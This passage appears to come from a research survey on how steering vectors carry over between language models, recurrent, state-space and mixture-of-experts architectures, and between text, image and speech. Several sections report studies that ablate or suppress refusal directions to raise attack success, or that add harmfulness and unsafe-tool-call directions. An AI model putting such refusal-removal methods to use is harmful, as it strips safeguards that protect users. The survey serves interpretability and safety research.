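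With thousands of dimensions, a linear map can fit its own training texts closely even if the models have little in common. A better test is to fit the map on texts about a different concept from the one being steered. For harmfulness, native vectors produced harmful output in 95% of cases on average across Llama 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, compared with at most 4% without steering. Vectors mapped with the matching texts averaged 94%. Those mapped with unrelated texts averaged 51%, about half the native effect, with a range from 32% to 94%. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) similarly fits a rotation on one set of concepts and steers with others.

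Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted their map on general text and chat data instead. It has the form

h_target ≈ A·h_source + p

Refusal vectors transferred between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B had about the same effect as native ones in both directions. The plotted averages cover only 15 responses at each strength, though, so the test could have missed moderate differences. The formula also adds the offset p to the mapped vector, but the offset should cancel because a steering vector is a difference between activations: (Aa + p) − (Ab + p) = A(a − b).

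In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families, and left out the maps' offset when transferring vectors. They tested steering between the same two Gemma models, using vectors that change the language of the answer. The transferred vectors worked on average, but the share of the native effect they kept clustered near zero for some languages and near 100% for others. More common languages tended to transfer better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than vectors for language.

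According to Bello and colleagues, linear maps of the form above gave mixed or negative results in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), which mainly used a nonlinear network to convert activations. Oozeer and colleagues also trained the conversion on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors, a weakness shared by Huang and colleagues' main test.

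Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, avoided this problem by fitting linear maps on harmless inputs only, as Poppi and colleagues did for image generators. They used the maps to transfer directions for unsafe tool calls, such as filtering job applicants by neighborhood income, from smaller models to larger ones. They then tested whether adding each direction increased unsafe calls and subtracting it reduced them.

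| Models | Mapped, added (points) | Native, added (points) | Mapped, subtracted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B to 27B | +76.0 | +0.9 | not tested |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | +3.6 | +7.4 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | +27.5 | +76.8 | −35.2 |

The mapped direction had about half the effect of the native direction in Ministral and about a third in Llama, where the native direction was applied at twice the strength. In Qwen, the native direction hardly worked, so the ratio there means little.

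Random directions changed the rates in the larger models by at most 1.6 points, but a second control weakens this otherwise convincing evidence for transfer. The researchers also built directions after shuffling the labels that recorded which prompts had led to unsafe calls. In Llama 3.1 70B, this control raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, more than the mapped direction did. A direction built from these prompts can therefore have a large effect even if it contains no reliable information about unsafe behavior. The safety gain in the same model also ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points, depending on which AI judge scored the calls.

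### Recurrent and state-space models

All the models in these mapping studies are transformers. A recurrent model has no attention over earlier tokens. It compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size and updates that state with each new token. State-space models such as Mamba do this with a rule of the form

state_new = exp(ΔA) × state_old + ΔB × input

where the step size Δ depends on the token. Suppose A = −1, B = 1, the old state is 2 and the input is 3. With Δ = 0.1, the new state is 2.11, so the token barely registers. With Δ = 2, it is 6.27, and most of the old state has gone.

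Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, used the difference-of-means method to compute new steering vectors for Mamba and for RWKV-v5, a recurrent model. These steered several behaviors, though often less strongly than in transformers of similar size. In Mamba, steering changed the probability of the chosen answer by at most 0.15. Adding a vector to the model's state also worked, but combining the two methods gave only slightly more control than using one alone.

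Steering had little or no effect on refusal in either Mamba or the comparison transformer, BTLM. The researchers had given both models the same general chat training, so the models may have had little tendency to refuse. In the larger pair, refusal steering was weaker in RWKV than in Llama 2 Chat, whose developers had trained it extensively to refuse. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether recurrent architectures resist safety steering.

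Stronger evidence comes from *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026). They fitted maps between transformers and two state-space models, Falcon-Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba, then ablated the mapped refusal direction in the target model. In all six transfers, this raised attack success about as much as ablating the target's own refusal direction, and far more than ablating a mapped random direction. The effect was weaker in the recurrent model RWKV-6. In Zamba2, which combines attention with Mamba layers, it was strong in the Mamba part and weaker in the attention part.

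They overstate the evidence that the models share a representation of refusal. They argue that a pure rotation is enough to align the models, and that a rotation can't construct a direction that isn't there. But a rotation can turn any single direction into any other, and they fitted their maps on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, so the fit could have aligned exactly that contrast. Their other checks give the claim some support. When they held out the hardest category of prompts, a harm classifier carried over from a transformer had an AUC of 0.75, close to the native classifier's 0.78. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, the AUC fell to 0.33. A map fitted only on harmless text would be a stricter test.

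The researchers also found that steering depended on where they computed the direction. Each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the model. Directions computed from a layer's output controlled refusal, while those computed from the running total led to broken text. This might help explain the weak refusal steering in the earlier study, which used the running total. But Bosco and Srinivasan report the same problem in Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and Arditi and colleagues had steered many transformers successfully with directions from the running total, so the finding may not apply generally.

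On Falcon-Mamba, steering triggered by a harm detector cut one attack's success rate from 98% to 5%. Returning a stock refusal whenever the same detector fired worked just as well.

There is still little other safety work on these architectures. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), for example, used steering to raise benchmark scores by an average of 8.27% across seven models.

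### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are usually transformers in which several networks, called experts, replace one part of each layer. A router sends each token to a few experts and adds their outputs, weighted by its scores. Two prompts can therefore pass through different experts, which might make a single steering direction less reliable.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that the usual steering method works on mixture-of-experts models when refitted to them. As a causal test, they used it to suppress refusal in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. Attack success was between 65% and 95%, depending on the model and its system prompt. One likely reason the method works is that it acts on the full layer output, after the model has combined the experts' results.

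They then computed directions from the output of one expert at a time. The best single expert recovered 78% of the full effect on average when the researchers could choose any layer and token position, but 54% at the location where full-layer steering worked best. Individual experts therefore carry much of the refusal signal, though less than the full layer.

Some earlier researchers had looked for "safety experts" that the router selects more often for harmful prompts, but Marbut and colleagues found that these experts were not reliable sources of steering directions. *RARE* (2026) suggests why. Routing differed much less between refusals and compliant answers to the same harmful query than between different queries. An expert selected often for harmful prompts may therefore be responding to their subject, and forcing the router to use it would not necessarily make the model refuse.

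## What do the results show about shared internal representations?

When a steering vector works in a second modality, it is tempting to conclude that the model represents the concept in the same way in both. There are four main accounts of how modalities relate inside models, and they make different predictions about transfer:

- Separately trained models converge on a common representation of the world.
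- A multimodal model passes every kind of input through its language backbone.
- Text and images occupy separate regions of a model's activation space but share directions within them.
- Text and images use largely separate circuits, with a few connections between them.

### Do models converge on one representation?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data, and even different modalities, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. Pictures and captions both record events in the world, so a good model of either should learn which things tend to occur together.

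Their mathematical argument describes an idealized case. Some training methods make the dot product of two items' vectors approximate the items' pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when a and b occur together more often than chance. Suppose 10% of scenes contain a beach, 2% contain a surfboard and 1% contain both. By chance, only 0.2% would contain both, so the PMI is log(1/0.2) = log 5, or about 1.6. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same in both modalities, and a vision model and a language model end up with the same dot products, up to a constant. Two sets of vectors with identical dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection. The hypothesis therefore predicts that a simple fitted map can carry a concept from one model to another, but not that a vector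 will work when copied unchanged.

Real pictures and captions don't correspond this neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can hardly express a belief in freedom of speech and a caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse.

Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence on text and images from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then measured the overlap. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbors out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

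Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that many similarity scores rise with a model's width and depth even when two models have nothing in common. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that pictures and captions no longer matched, and found the score τ that shuffled data exceeds only about 5% of the time. If s is the score for the real pairs, the corrected score is

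max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a τ of 0.30, and a larger model scores 0.50 with a τ of 0.45. Their corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the larger model no longer appears to have an advantage. Centered kernel alignment compares the overall pattern of similarities. With this correction, its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart those items are.

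Even the agreement on neighbors may be coarse. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so two models can agree just by placing cars near other cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the overlap between text and images among the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between text and images stayed stable when measured on the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the gap.

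Other critics question the philosophical claim. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures can't establish what a representation is about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different modalities have similar structure but denies that this structure reflects a deeper reality. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

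These objections matter less for transfer, which needs only a usable correspondence between two models. Coarse agreement may be enough to steer between broad categories, such as happy and sad, but it is less likely to be enough for safeguards that depend on one detail of a scene.

Xing and colleagues provide some of the better evidence that a fitted map can carry vectors from one model to another. Their emotion vectors from Ministral 3 and Qwen3-VL initially had cosine similarities near zero. They ran both models on ImageNet photographs, fitted a map between their activations, and used it to map emotion vectors computed from faces. The average similarity rose to 0.47, and the mapped vectors could steer the second model. Because both models had learned from images as well as text, this is evidence of convergence between architectures but doesn't show convergence between modalities.

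Results from safety directions are more mixed. When Huang and colleagues fitted a map between language models on texts unrelated to harm, harmfulness vectors transferred through it kept only about half of their native effect. Poppi and colleagues found little benefit from using larger language models to steer image generators, although larger models should be better sources of steering vectors if they are closer to a common representation.

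### Does everything pass through language?

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a language model maps different kinds of input into a shared space in its middle layers, and that its dominant training language, usually English, anchors this space. To test this, they applied the model's final word-prediction step to its intermediate activations. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, its activations from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese word. When LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue or black images, the word closest to its activations in some middle layers was the name of the color more than 20% of the time.

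They also tested whether the model uses this space. They gave pictures containing two colors to Chameleon, a model that processes text and images, and replaced the activations for one color with a vector computed from English color words. Using two colors let them check that the vector changed how the model represented one part of the picture and didn't just make it repeat a word. Such interventions reliably changed the models' answers, including the audio model SALMONN's answers about sounds.

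Chakraborty and colleagues argue for text-only unlearning on the grounds that every answer comes from the language model, whatever the input. If that is right, a safeguard in the language layers will also cover images and speech. Their argument is closer to the claim that controlling text is enough to make a multimodal model safe, which Wu and colleagues don't make.

The speech results fit this prediction well, since Foo and Lee found that refusal of spoken requests depends on directions in the language layers. The success of text-only unlearning on image prompts fits too. But Zhang and colleagues' open models refused much less often when part of the request was in an image, which would not have happened if every input reached the shared space equally well.

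Timing may explain some of this difference. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that activations for image tokens become similar to those for matching text only in later layers, after the model has already passed the image's information to other tokens. Copying the late activations back into earlier layers raised accuracy on visual questions by 4.6 points, which closed about a third of the gap with text. A harmful image might likewise start to resemble harmful text too late to trigger a refusal. This would fit Xu and colleagues' finding that pictures and captions have dissimilar activations at the layers where refusal starts, but the copying experiment didn't test refusal.

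### Separate regions, shared directions

Researchers call the separation between text and image activations the modality gap. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) measures it in CLIP and SigLIP, two models that learn to match images with text. On average, two images or two texts were closer together than an image and a text. Zeng and colleagues found a similar gap in unified models, but the text and image vectors for the same concept often pointed in similar directions.

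Raw cosine similarities can hide this gap. In UniAR's middle layers, two random activations had a similarity of about 0.75 if they came from the same modality and 0.65 if they came from different ones. The activations share a large common component, so the researchers subtracted the overall average before comparing positions.

If text and images share directions but not positions, a difference vector computed on text should transfer to images, but a threshold fitted on text should not. The steering experiments on vision-language models are consistent with this. D'Incà and colleagues had to re-center image activations before their text-derived gate could separate safe from unsafe images, and Zhang and colleagues found that the steering strength needed to produce a refusal differed between text and images.

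In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors were nearly perpendicular for every concept except color. The text vectors still steered its images about as well as the image vectors did, so shared directions can't be the only way for a vector to transfer.

### Separate circuits, a few bridges

A circuit is a small set of a model's components, such as attention heads and neurons, that can account for most of its performance on a task. Nikankin and colleagues compared circuits for five tasks, including counting, arithmetic and recalling facts, in three vision-language models. Each task had a text version and an image version. For each version, they found the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

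The overlap between a text circuit and an image circuit is the number of components they share divided by the number in at least one of them, corrected for chance. If the text circuit has 10 components, the image circuit has 20 and they share 5, the overlap before correction is 5/25, or 20%. The average overlap in the study was 18%. It was close to zero among components that process the text or image itself, 12% among those that process the question, and 38% at the position where the answer begins.

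Different components can still do the same job. Swapping the question or answer parts between the text and image circuits hardly affected performance, but swapping the parts that process the text or image reduced performance to that of random components. The models therefore seem to process text and images differently, then use interchangeable components to produce the answer.

Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for connections between modalities in CLIP, two versions of SigLIP, and AIMv2, an autoregressive vision-language model. They used sparse autoencoders to express each embedding as a combination of a few concepts. Almost all of the most heavily used concepts were active only for images or only for text. The researchers then gave each pair of concepts a bridge score, which multiplies how strongly the two are active together on matching images and captions by the cosine similarity of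 their directions. An image concept for surfboards had strong links to several related text concepts. The bridges are therefore links between single-modality concepts rather than concepts that both modalities share.

The autoencoders may exaggerate this separation. They keep only the strongest concepts for each input, so they can select a concept for just one modality even if its direction barely distinguishes images from text. The models also aren't chat models with refusal training, so their structure may be a poor guide to refusal.

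If modalities use separate circuits with a few connections between them, transfer would depend on the concept, and changing the components that one modality uses might not affect the other. This fits the steering results, where emotion transferred well but left and right did not. It also fits the modal aphasia experiments, where models learned to draw people they could barely describe, even though the weights that stored the new knowledge also produce text.

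### Which results separate the accounts?

In the study by Zeng and colleagues, text vectors usually steered images better than image vectors steered text. This seems to be limited evidence for a model organized around language, since a shared direction should work equally well both ways. The asymmetry comes mainly from Emu3.5 and Liquid, whose native image vectors were weak, and UniAR showed no consistent asymmetry. Liu and colleagues' unlearning experiments are evidence against a model organized around language, since forgetting a fact in text carried over poorly to questions that used a picture.

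The knowledge edits that Gao and colleagues tested usually changed a model's text answers but seldom its pictures, whereas steering vectors for mood or formality, computed from text, readily changed pictures. Separate circuits could explain this difference. An edit changes weights that the model uses to recall a fact in text, and the model may make little use of them when generating images. A steering vector acts directly on the image tokens.

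However, the edited models pass text to a separate diffusion network, while the steered ones generate text and images with the same weights. Editing a fact in UniAR and steering the same attribute with a vector would show how much of the difference in results comes from the method.

Refusal of spoken requests depends on the language layers, which supports a common language backbone, at least for models that answer in text. The result also fits with separate circuits for text and images, because refusing is part of producing the answer, and the two circuits were interchangeable at that stage.

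A combination of these accounts fits the results best. Models process text, images and speech differently at first, then use much of the same machinery to answer in text. A safeguard that acts on this shared machinery can cover several kinds of input, if the input triggers it. Its effect on generated pictures is less predictable, because the part of the model that produces images may not use the activations that the safeguard changes. The success of fitted maps only partly supports the separate idea that independently trained models converge.

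### Rules for interpreting transfer results

A model doesn't always use the information that researchers can read from its activations. A classifier can exploit any difference between two groups, but the model's behavior depends only on differences that its later layers respond to. For example, Foo and Lee found an early-layer speech direction that separated harmful from harmless requests but hardly affected refusal. An ablation with no effect can also mislead. When Foo and Lee removed a direction inside the speech encoder, only 2% to 3% of the removed component survived the encoder's final normalization and averaging, so they treat the lack of effect as uninformative.

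Two vectors with low cosine similarity can still have the same effect, because later layers can respond to more than one direction. Suppose a later layer computes a happiness score by adding the first two coordinates of an activation. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding either one raises the score by 1. Something similar may happen in Emu3.5 and in the vision-language models that Xing and colleagues steered with emotion vectors.

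Researchers can learn little about visual representations from successfully steering a model through its text encoder, as Poppi and colleagues did, because the image network may just be responding to a milder description. To learn more, researchers need to intervene on the image tokens or inside the denoiser.

A vector's failure when copied unchanged between separately trained models is weak evidence that they represent the concept differently, because the models probably use different coordinates. Success with a fitted map is stronger evidence of a shared representation when the map is fitted to data unrelated to the concept, as in the test with ImageNet photographs, because the fitting can't have aligned the contrast being tested.

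A direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts captures every average difference between them, including differences in topic and wording. Suppose the first coordinate measures harm and the second measures how much a prompt sounds like a command. If the harmful prompts average (3, 4) and the harmless ones average (0, 0), the normalized direction is (0.6, 0.8), which gives more weight to sounding like a command than to harm. Wording may partly explain why ablation had a much smaller effect in the speech experiments once the harmless prompts were natural instead of template-based.

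Emotion vectors also depend on the examples used to compute them. Xing and colleagues measured how closely the relationships among six emotions matched between sets of vectors, where 1 is a perfect match. The median score was 0.95 for different models using the same source of examples, but 0.66 for the same model using different sources. A vector that works only with the examples used to compute it may represent those examples more than the concept, so researchers should also test it on examples from another source.
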